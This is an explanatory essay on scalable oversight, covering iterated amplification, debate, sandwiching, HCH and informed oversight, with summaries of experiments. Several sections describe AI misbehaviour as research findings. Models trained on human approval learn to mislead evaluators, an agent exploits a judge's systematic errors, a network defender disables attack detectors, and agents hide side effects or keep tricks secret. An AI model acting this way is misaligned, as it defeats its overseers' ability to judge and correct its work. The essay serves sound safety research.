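# Iterated amplification and whether a weaker overseer can judge a stronger agent's work through its arguments

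## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed one approach, iterated amplification, in 2018. A person helped by copies of the current system oversees the training of a slightly better one, and the process repeats. The approach depends on the person being able to tell good finished work from bad, even when the system that did the work knows more or reasons better. The open question is whether arguments from that system and from an opponent can enable the person to do this.

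A case from autumn 2026 shows the problem in an unusually favourable form. In October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Existence is the first part of one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A committee of five physicists set out to check the claim. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages, which they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They were still able to accept the result, on November 10, because the proof came with about a million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step.

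That left the physicists a narrower job. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the theorem proved is the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Even the small part left to human judgment is disputed. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the official description of the prize problem requires this kind of existence proof to establish further properties, and that OpenAI did not establish them. There was a related difficulty with an earlier OpenAI proof, of the Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, though the team's leader thinks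 the code does solve the problem.

Most work can't be checked mechanically the way Lean checks a proof. Someone who must accept or reject a research plan, a long report or a large program has to rely on reading, testing and argument. In this field, the *agent* is the AI system whose work is being evaluated, and the *product* is the finished work. The *overseer* evaluates the product and can be a person, a model, or a person helped by models. An overseer who gives a verdict after reading arguments acts as a *judge*.

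### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Verdicts affect more than the product being judged because developers use them to train agents. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's outputs. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so the developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the agent to raise its predicted ratings. The number that training is meant to increase is called the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model supplies the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a judge model vote eight times on each solution to a mathematics problem and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave a reward of 0.75.

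This procedure doesn't check whether a solution is correct. If a correct but terse solution wins four votes and a wrong but confident one wins six, training will make confident wrong solutions more common. Scattered mistakes by the judge mostly add noise, but the agent can learn to trigger mistakes that the judge makes regularly. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the evaluator's score without doing the task better. It is called *judge hacking* when the agent uses arguments to exploit the judge's systematic errors.

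*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether the product is correct, whether a person with little time approves it, and how it scores on the proxy that training uses for approval. In a pilot for the programming experiment, evaluators checked programs mostly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the agent for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, evaluators who had ten minutes and could run the code approved 14.3 percentage points more of the agent's programs, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Among wrong programs, the rate of mistaken approval rose by 18.3 points. In a parallel experiment on questions about long stories, which used a reward model that imitated human verdicts on arguments, mistaken approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

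Nobody had instructed these models to mislead. They were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. But the mechanism requires only that the judge makes regular errors and that the model gets enough training to find them.

### The product and the process that made it

An overseer can judge a product without understanding the process the agent used to produce it, as the Yang–Mills committee did. That process includes the agent's private reasoning, the attempts it abandoned and whatever led it to prefer one design over another. Kenton and colleagues let the agent reason in hidden text and showed the judge only the solution.

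Flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, so judging an answer is different from judging the reasoning behind it. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on the final answer alone. They point out that a judge who spots a flaw in the reasoning still does not know whether the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem from scratch to find out. The difficulty of judging therefore depends a good deal on whether the verdict is about the answer or the reasoning.

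The overseer may see only the agent's product, or it may also see the agent's argument for the product, the agent's answers to questions, or an opponent's criticism. Sometimes the overseer is deliberately shown less. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who works for Anthropic, describes using an Anthropic model to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. To check the change, which came to more than a million lines, he relied on a large existing test suite and on other copies of the model acting as reviewers. Each reviewer saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found a passage that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

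Researchers use the term *informed oversight* for when an overseer can learn whatever an agent knows that bears on the quality of its work. Arguments are one way for the agent to convey that knowledge, but the agent can also use them to mislead. An overseer who never hears the arguments can't be misled by them, but also doesn't learn what the agent knows about the work's weak points.

### Four ways of being the weaker party

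"Weaker overseer" can mean at least four things, and experiments differ in which they create.

The overseer may have less information than the agent. Many debate experiments use QuALITY, a set of comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The debaters read the story, and the judge sees only the excerpts they quote.

The overseer may have less knowledge, meaning it lacks the background to use information it can see. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes GPQA, a test of biology, chemistry and physics questions written by people with doctoral-level training. Experts from other fields do poorly on it even after searching the web for half an hour or more.

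A judge can also be weaker at reasoning, which means it has the facts and the background but cannot complete the inference. Kenton and colleagues created this condition in one experiment by turning off the judge model's step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words.

Finally, the overseer may have less time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people had five minutes to answer a question about a QuALITY story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

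We cannot generalize a result on one of these gaps to the others, because different things close them. Enough quotation closes an information gap completely. According to the talk, in a very long QuALITY debate the debaters end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can then read it and ignore them. But no amount of quotation gives a physicist a chemist's training, and more facts do not help a judge who cannot follow the reasoning from the facts to the conclusion.

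In the study by Bowman and colleagues, participants answering questions about stories asked an AI assistant for passages and looked them up in the text. With specialist exam questions, they had no text to consult. They learned to trust the assistant on facts and distrust its long chains of reasoning, and they sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they could not check them. So when a judge does well with a hidden text, that is good evidence that the judge can use checkable quotations, but much weaker evidence that the judge can follow an argument beyond its own competence.

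The gaps also overlap in practice. An overseer who has only five minutes for a long story is short of time, and also short of information because most of the story goes unread.

### Sandwiching

Researchers cannot score an overseer on questions to which nobody knows the answer. The usual way round this is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task that the model can do better than non-experts but not as well as experts. The non-experts cannot do the task reliably or supervise it unaided, while the experts can. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then measure how well they did.

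Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with known correct answers in place of the experts. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, participants alone scored 57.2%, the model at its best scored 65.6%, and participants who could chat with the model scored 75.4%. Published estimates put experts at about 90%. On the timed stories, the corresponding figures were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%, compared with 93.5% for people without a time limit. The researchers excluded one of the five participants in each group from the results because that person did so well alone (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories) that there was no gap for the model to fill.

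Later work fills these roles differently. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who requests software in plain language but can neither fully specify nor check it, and an expert who took no part in making the software assesses the result. Kenton and colleagues replaced the non-expert with a weaker model. They kept the correct answers out of both the main baseline training and the debate training, and used them only for scoring. This restriction makes the experiment informative, because a developer who had the correct answers would train on them and would not need a judge.

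Sandwiching can only use tasks that someone or something can already grade correctly, but it is meant to stand in for cases where nobody can grade the agent's work.

### Debate, consultancy and critics

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right, which also determines their rewards. In the talk's version, each debater defends one of two answers. If the judge ends up 75% confident in one answer, its defender gets a small positive reward and the opponent gets a small negative one. Kenton and colleagues used a looser form, in which one debater writes a solution and the other argues that it is wrong. If the first gets a reward of 0.75, the second gets 0.25.

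A *critic* is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work and reports them to the judge. The second debater in that looser form of debate is a critic that gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is good. Developers can also reward a critic for being accurate.

*Consultancy* is the usual comparison for debate. One AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Comparing the two methods shows how much the opponent contributes, and Elasky and colleagues use the comparison this way on programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Consultancy is a low baseline, though, because an unopposed advocate for a wrong answer can make the judge less accurate than hearing no arguments would. Debate can therefore beat consultancy and still do no better than a judge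 who heard no arguments.

### How researchers score judges and methods

The simplest score for a judge is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. When most products are correct, a judge can score well by approving nearly everything. For example, two judges might review the same 100 products, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong.

| Measure | Judge who approves 63 of the correct and 15 of the wrong | Judge who approves all 100 |
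|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 100% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.44 | 0 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong products that the judge approves. An F1 score is calculated separately for each kind of verdict and combines how often that verdict is right with the share of real cases it catches. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "correct" and "wrong", so a judge who never catches an error cannot score well. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely verdicts match the truth, from −1 for a judge who is always wrong, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for perfect agreement. Kenton and colleagues treat a fall in this coefficient during training as their sign of reward hacking.

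For a whole training method the common measure is *performance gap recovered*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It needs three scores, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out: the weak supervisor's own, that of a strong model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and that of the same strong model trained on correct labels. The formula is:

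performance gap recovered = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A value of 0 means the method gained nothing over the weak score, and 1 means it did as well as training on correct labels. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained on the judge's verdicts alone peaked at 72.6% accuracy, one trained through debate at 74.7%, and one trained on correct answers at 77.3%. Debate therefore gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, a value of about 0.45.

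The percentage of the gap recovered depends heavily on which score counts as "weak". Burns and colleagues start from the supervisor's own score, whereas Kenton and colleagues start from the score of an agent that the judge has already trained. The judge model itself solved 66.7% of the problems. If that score were the starting point, the same debate run would have recovered about 76% of the gap, and the run without debate about 56%.

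## Iterated amplification: the procedure and the experiments on it

Iterated amplification is meant to provide a training signal for work that no person could do or grade alone. It assumes that someone who can't answer a hard question can often name easier questions that would help, and can combine the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train a model to copy people's verdicts on such designs, but those verdicts may be poor, and evidence of how a real system performs takes about ten years to arrive. However, a person can split the comparison into usefulness, cost and risk, and then split those again, down to questions like what similar projects cost to build.

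### The procedure

The method starts with a person, H, and a model in training, X. H and several copies of X form a composite system, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplify^H(X). Given a question, H asks a subquestion that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, repeats this for a fixed number of turns, then answers the original question. In the second half of each round, called distillation, X learns to give that same answer directly, without H or the subquestions.

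H's time is expensive, so the researchers also train a predictor, H', to imitate H's part of the work. Four processes run at once:

1. H and the copies of X answer some questions, and the system records every decision H makes.
2. H' trains on these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H' takes H's place and, with the copies of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

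The training of H' has to continue throughout, because H sees better subanswers as X improves and responds to them differently.

No one ever supplies a correct answer to the main question. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and weighs the subanswers. In the transit case, that standard includes value judgments, such as how much risk a city should accept. The hope is that X learns these judgments along with the skill.

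### A sum in three rounds

Suppose each question is to find the sum of neighbouring entries in the list 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6, 8. H can only look up entries and add two numbers. X starts by answering at random.

In the first round, H gets no useful help from X. When asked for the sum of two neighbouring entries, H looks them up and adds them. The sums for the four pairs are 8, 9, 5 and 14. X trains on many such pairs from many lists until it can give the sum of any pair immediately.

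In the second round, each question covers four entries, which is too many for H alone. H splits the first four into two pairs, asks X for the sum of each pair, and adds the answers, 8 and 9, to get 17. The same method gives 5 + 14 = 19 for the last four. X then trains on these four-entry sums.

In the third round H asks X for the sum of each half of the list, gets 17 and 19, and answers 36. X trains on sums of eight. If the training keeps working, X can sum 1,024 numbers after ten rounds, although H never does more than one addition per question. (Real training has no clean rounds. The four processes run continuously, on a mixture of easy and hard questions.)

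At the start of the third round, X can sum four numbers and the composite can sum eight, so the composite is ahead by one split and one addition. X then catches up, and the composite regains its lead only because its copies of X have also improved. Christiano and colleagues describe the composite as "modestly smarter" than X throughout. They argue that a small lead is enough, because if ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X can still learn from them.

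This is how the method is supposed to solve the problem of a weaker overseer. H alone falls further behind X with every round, but H with X's help does not, as long as H's coordination still adds something to what X can do alone. The weakness is that H has to trust the subanswers. If X had given 18 for the first half of the list, H would have answered 37 and X would have learned 37. Such errors can build up over the rounds.

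### The ideal limit: a tree of people

Each new version of X imitates H working with copies of a slightly earlier version. If every imitation were perfect, the final X would behave like a huge tree of people consulting one another. Christiano called this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it through a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answers Hugh would give if he could consult the machine.

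Readers of the post asked how the recursion ends. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the tree never ends and nobody in it does any work. It ends if he answers what he can and passes on only smaller questions. Another reader worried that many machines fit the definition, including one with a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't single out one machine unless the chain of questions eventually ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

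It is also unclear what such a tree could accomplish. One reader proposed ten levels of people, where each person has a day to think and can ask the level below ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could start without knowing calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Both guesses depend on whether people with very little time each can together build up an understanding that none of them has alone.

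A trained model may also fall well short of the tree. X has to answer immediately a question that the composite spent much longer on, which is possible only if a shorter method exists. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives chess as an example of a task with no such method. A large enough tree of people could play perfectly by exploring every possible game, but no amount of distillation would compress that search into a fast model. But X doesn't have to follow H's steps. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own shortcuts, and they regard the decomposition as a way to produce training data.

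### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

In the sum example, X learns by imitation, so it trains only on answers the composite has produced. X can also learn by reward, with the composite scoring X's answers or picking the better of two. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need learning by reward.

When X is trained by reward, it can find answers that the composite could not have produced. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633. If the composite has no method for finding them, it has no answer for X to imitate. But an X trained by reward can try pairs until it finds 89 and 97, which the composite can check with one multiplication. X is then better at this task than the composite overseeing it, but the composite can still judge X's answers reliably.

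A transit design has no such check. If X proposes a layout that nobody in the composite would have thought of, H has to ask copies of X about its cost, capacity and risks. X still earns its reward if the layout has a defect that H doesn't ask about or that the copies gloss over. The composite is slightly better than X at producing answers, but that is no longer enough, because it may be unable to judge an answer it could not have produced. To judge such an answer, the composite needs informed oversight of X.

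Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, works out what each version leads to. Imitation tends towards HCH, though only with unlimited data, model size and training time. Reward generally leads to a different tree, in which people alternate with models that each try to win a person's approval. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that this tree is safe. Its models might offer ideas that no person would have had, which is an advantage if people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them. They might also offer ideas that only sound good. Developers will notice if those ideas fail quickly, but training by reward will look better than it is if the failures take years to appear.

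Hubinger mentions one way to recover HCH when training X with reward: score each answer by how close it comes to what the person would have done before seeing it. That seems to me to give up the advantage of reward, because X then gets no extra reward for an answer the composite could not have made.

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano guesses that the reward version can probably match the full ability of the underlying learning algorithm and that the imitation version probably can't. That is a reason to prefer the reward version, which depends on judging. He also thinks a wary person who ignores surprising suggestions gets a less capable system, but one more likely to reflect that person's interests.

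### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the imitation version on five small computing tasks. In one, X gets a table that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to strings of six binary digits, and must add up the values for every string that fits a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star stands for either digit. H splits the problem in half, as in the example above, by filling the first star with 0 and then with 1, asking X for both sums, and adding them. The other tasks were to apply a shuffle of 64 items many times, evaluate a variable defined through a chain of other variables, find the root of the tree containing a given point, and find the shortest distance between two points in a network.

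H was a short hand-written program. It could ask basic factual questions, such as the value for a single string, and it always got the true answer. These lookups were the composite's only source of information about the particular table or network.

Some decompositions did not make the questions smaller. To find the first step on the shortest route between two points, H asked X that same question, then got a second candidate either by asking X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. H checked that both candidates were neighbours, asked X for distances, and kept the closer one. Each comparison improved the choice only slightly, but this was enough for X to learn the task from a random initialisation.

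X learned all five tasks almost as fast as the same kind of model trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, because H' only had to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

The result shows that the loop can be stable, since X started from random answers and ended up correct even though its training target kept changing. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. A program replaced the person, so the experiments don't test whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way they would do it. All five tasks have answers that a computer can calculate, whereas the method is meant for tasks where no such calculation exists. X learned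 by imitation rather than from reward. The training questions also already covered every subquestion that H would ask, which a developer working on a realistic task would have to arrange.

The use of imitation matters most for whether a weaker overseer can judge a stronger agent's work. H was designed to split questions correctly, and training X by imitation gave it no incentive to persuade anyone, so the composite never encountered work that was both convincing and wrong.

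### Can people split up real tasks?

The assumption that hard questions break down into easier ones is called the factored cognition hypothesis. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* points out that it has to hold at every level of difficulty. If X can answer very hard questions, but questions one level harder don't break down into ones X can answer, progress may stop there. It may also stop if a good breakdown exists but H isn't clever enough to find it.

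Christiano and colleagues are optimistic because human organisations often do much better than any individual. They think copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, since the copies have no office politics or competing interests, and that the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. The main doubt, which Hubinger raises, is that some problems may need a flash of intuition that a tree of people can't reproduce, in which case a model that imitates the tree won't solve them either.

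The research organisation Ought (2020) tested factored cognition with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a short argument for the claim, with subclaims and supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw only a single step of the argument, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

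Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the longer arguments, which averaged about four steps, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining judges' estimates after seeing the data. Two other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not show that the longer arguments worked better than one-step arguments, which reached 65%.

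The mistakes are more informative than the scores because they show how the rules could leave an honest opponent without a usable reply. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Evidence against the claim was scattered across the review, such as a mention that one character was a college graduate, but the opponent could reply only with short quotations. In another argument, the subclaims didn't support the conclusion. The judges overlooked the gap, and the opponent had no quotation from the review that could point it out. Ought proposed letting opponents explain their objections in their own words, but had not yet tested this.

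### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used real people and training by reward on a real task, getting the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. Asking people to read a whole book before rating each summary would have cost over 50 times as much per data point, so they split the task. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Paid raters compared two summaries of the same input, and the researchers trained the model to produce the kind the raters preferred. At higher levels, the input was the model's own earlier summaries, so the raters could work quickly without having read the book.

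For the final test, raters did read the books, which were the 40 most popular of 2020, and scored summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got those scores too, but the model's average was far below the human average.

The largest model did significantly better when trained with reward than when it only imitated summaries written by people. In a separate comparison on short passages, a smaller model did better when trained on 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons than on 20,000 written summaries, and raters could make comparisons three times as fast as they could write summaries. This supports the expectation that training with reward gives better results for the same amount of human time.

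Splitting the task also caused errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also note that the method can miss a growing resentment that shows only in small details, each too minor to be included in any chapter summary. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level because they inherited the errors from every level below. Training on the upper levels did not improve on training on the first part of the tree alone.

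Raters were told to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given, so at the upper levels, a rater who followed the instructions would approve a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake. A benefit of the method is that anyone who suspects such a mistake can trace it back down the tree to the original passage, but someone has to suspect it first.

Wu and colleagues regard their work as a special case of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. They left out the last step, in which one model would learn to go straight from book to summary.

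### Decomposition with recent models

Language models have improved greatly since 2021, and recent results separate carrying out a known decomposition from finding a good one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, studied the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had tended to fail beyond five or six discs.

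Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, which saw only the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without error.

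The voting explains most of this. If a vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, then the right move wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

where k is the required lead. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves would get through 1,000 moves only 37% of the time without voting. With a required lead of three, the wrong move wins about once in a billion, and a million moves should succeed 99.9% of the time. The calculation assumes independent errors. A few moves turned out to be unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of votes.

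Voting can address one weakness of amplification by stopping errors in subanswers from spreading, as long as the errors are independent and the right answer is the most common one. But the prompt supplied the strategy, as the hand-written H did in 2018, and the system involved no training. Meyerson and colleagues also had models propose the splits and vote on them, and report promising early results on long multiplication.

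In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a much wider range of tasks and reversed the roles of 2018. GPT-5-mini split the questions, and people answered the subquestions on which the model was unsure. The model then combined the answers into a final one. The researchers used this method on the questions where the model had been least confident. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, by 18 on a set of very hard academic questions and by 10 on factual questions that need a web search. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA, the specialist science test. There were only 122 test questions across eight sources, so each of these figures comes from a handful of questions. On the story questions, the model passed just 0.5% of its subquestions to people, so most of that gain probably came from the model's own work. Across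 the full test set, the method scored 69.2%, against 68.9% for the model alone.

Splitting gave no improvement on the three sets of questions about detecting deception because the model split up the wrong part of the task. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI system might be acting suspiciously, it wrote subquestions about the gardening advice and none about the system's behavior. An overseer who lets the model choose the subquestions can therefore miss what it was supposed to judge, even if every subanswer is correct. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats it as an open problem to determine which tasks split usefully and how to preserve the aim of oversight when splitting them.

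Combining the subanswers is also difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the subtasks of a vague research problem still need judgment, and that existing methods can't combine subanswers that are uncertain and related to one another. Suppose a report depends on ten findings and H is 90% confident in each. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all ten findings hold is about 35%. If the only possible error is a mistaken assumption shared by all ten, the chance is 90%. H needs to know which case is closer to the truth, but ten copies of the same model may well share a mistaken assumption without any of them reporting it.

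## Is checking a product easier than making it?

When iterated amplification trains with reward, the overseer has to judge answers it could not have produced. The usual reason for optimism is that checking work takes less skill and effort than doing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives puzzles as the clearest example, since a Sudoku can take a long time to solve but anyone can check a finished grid. He also notes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

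Arguments let a person check a wider range of work. Few people can find the subtle bugs in a large program. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that it is much easier for him to confirm a bug that another model points out than to find it himself. An agent can also help a person check its own good work. If a step in a proof looks odd but has a reason behind it, the agent can explain it, and training encourages this because a convincing explanation raises the score.

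The optimists' case holds only if the reason is short enough for the overseer to follow and someone who knows it gains by giving it. They would be wrong about any kind of work where people shown a sound explanation and a faulty one usually can't tell them apart.

### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

Christiano pointed out in 2016 that an overseer can misjudge even an agent less clever than itself, because the agent, while producing its work, may have thought of something the overseer didn't. He called this the informed oversight problem. Taylor et al. (2016) included it among eight research topics, describing it as the question of how to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess its performance accurately.

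Arbital's *Informed oversight* uses U(y) for the true value of a product y and B(y) for the score the overseer gives it. Training on B works as well as training on U if the agent can't predict which scores are too high or too low. Christiano proposes a similar test with two products that the agent expects to get the same score. If the agent can tell which one the overseer would really prefer, it knows something that the score leaves out.

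Arbital gives the example of a Sudoku with many solutions, unlike the ones in newspapers. The agent solves the puzzle but submits only some of the digits, and the overseer wants to reward digits that belong to a complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will probably use different digits, and that difference doesn't show whether the agent's digits are good. Finding a solution that contains the agent's digits may be much harder than finding any solution. The agent can confirm that its digits are good because it has the rest of the grid.

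In Christiano's example, the overseer wants original art and the agent copies an existing painting. Even if the overseer is a better painter and critic than the agent, it may never have seen the original. To rule out copying, it would have to compare the picture with everything the agent has seen, while the agent needed only one painting to copy. If the agent looked the painting up in an external memory, the overseer can check the record. But if training stored the painting in the agent's weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, no such record exists, and Christiano thought overseers would need new techniques to recover the information.

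The agent can settle the Sudoku case with an argument, by showing the rest of the grid, and it has every incentive to do so. But an agent that has painted an original picture has no similar way to prove that it is original. Only copying has a short proof, which is to put the copy next to its source. A comment on the Arbital page makes the same point about pictures that might carry a hidden message, where a short proof can show that a picture is bad but not that it is good. The commenter thinks the real question is how to elicit the negative arguments, since the agent does worse by volunteering them.

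An opponent or critic would gain by exposing a copied painting, but it has to know the source. In iterated amplification the helpers are copies of the agent, so they may have the same original in their weights, though they may not recognise it when asked. If critics made from the agent's own weights regularly exposed copied paintings, informed oversight would be much less of an obstacle than Christiano feared.

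Christiano's later restatement uses a case with higher stakes, in which a developer wants an AI system to protect a network and rewards it whenever no attack shows up. Training may then favour actions that disable the attack detectors over actions that stop attackers. The developer could instead reward only actions whose benefits the overseer understands in advance, though Christiano expects any wary overseer to make the system less capable. He has compared this choice to one faced by a person whose AI system designs a particle accelerator and defends the design with a physics argument the person can't understand. The person can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do.

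Christiano concluded that the overseer has to be more capable than the agent in the strict sense of knowing everything the agent knows. One commenter asked why the overseer couldn't imagine having thought of the action itself and ask how much it would approve. Christiano replied that when people make sophisticated decisions themselves, they understand why those decisions work. The commenter noted that this isn't always so, because people also repeat what has worked before without knowing why. Christiano accepted that this kind of reasoning carries the same risk, but thought an overseer who gave it up would fall behind.

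### Rewarding the agent for explaining itself

Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding an agent with the overseer's score for its product plus a bonus for how much its explanation tells the overseer. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when an honest explanation would lower the score, the agent does better by choosing a product it can explain well, even if it isn't very good, or by choosing one that only looks good and keeping quiet about it.

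Suppose an agent that paints has these options, with invented numbers:

| What the agent submits | Score for the picture | Information given | Total if information counts once | Total if it counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy, unexplained | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| The same copy, with its source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A good original, explained | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| A weak original made by an elaborate method, explained | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

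The overseer would want the good original, but no bonus makes it the best choice for the agent. The unexplained copy earns more than the original if information counts less than 1.5 times, and above that the elaborate picture does, because there is more to say about it. With other numbers some bonus would work, but a developer who can't tell a copy from an original has no way to find it.

Saunders proposes an overseer that remembers what it learned from earlier explanations. It uses that knowledge to score each product before reading the new explanation, and gives a bonus only for information it didn't already have. The first time the agent copies a painting and says so, it gets 9 plus the bonus. If it tries the same thing again, the overseer knows the trick and gives it a low score and no bonus. An agent that cares only about its reward for the current picture therefore no longer loses anything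 by being honest, but one that planned ahead would keep its best tricks secret.

The explanations also have to generalise. Learning how the agent picks its sources might help the overseer recognise the next copied picture, but learning only that one picture copies one painting wouldn't. Saunders adds that the agent earns a high reward only once for each type of explanation, which makes explaining hard to learn, and that it may be able to use a trick for some time before it can explain it, during which nobody could detect the problem. The proposal would fail outright if overseers who had read many explanations of a trick still approved new variants of it.

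### Products that do something extra

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection to iterated amplification in 2018. People can often check that a product does what they asked, but they can't easily check that it does nothing else. His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it and count the moves, but the program might also use the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, and no test of its cube-solving would reveal that.

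Yudkowsky thought that imitation could avoid this in principle, since an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have only that person's properties. But he doubted that anyone could train such an imitation without already having an extremely powerful and possibly dangerous system. An imitation that merely passes for the person could still have faults that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer with some insight into the agent's thinking, so that the overseer could tell when the agent had chosen an action for a hidden side effect. He also wanted separate methods for finding situations where an agent would behave badly. He called both problems hard and said that if someone showed him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

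Both sides agree that the scheme needs informed oversight but disagree about whether anyone can achieve it. Researchers could test this by planting extra functions in products and seeing whether overseers find them. If overseers did, that would weaken Yudkowsky's objection, especially if they still found the extra functions after training had rewarded the agent for hiding them.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a tree of people who each work for one day would give the overseer the understanding it needs. His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. If people who could learn no more than algebra in their day somehow invented it together, none of them could tell whether the group was using it for good or for harm, and their good intentions would not affect the result. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Ought experiment,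 where no judge saw a whole argument and a gap in one argument went unnoticed.

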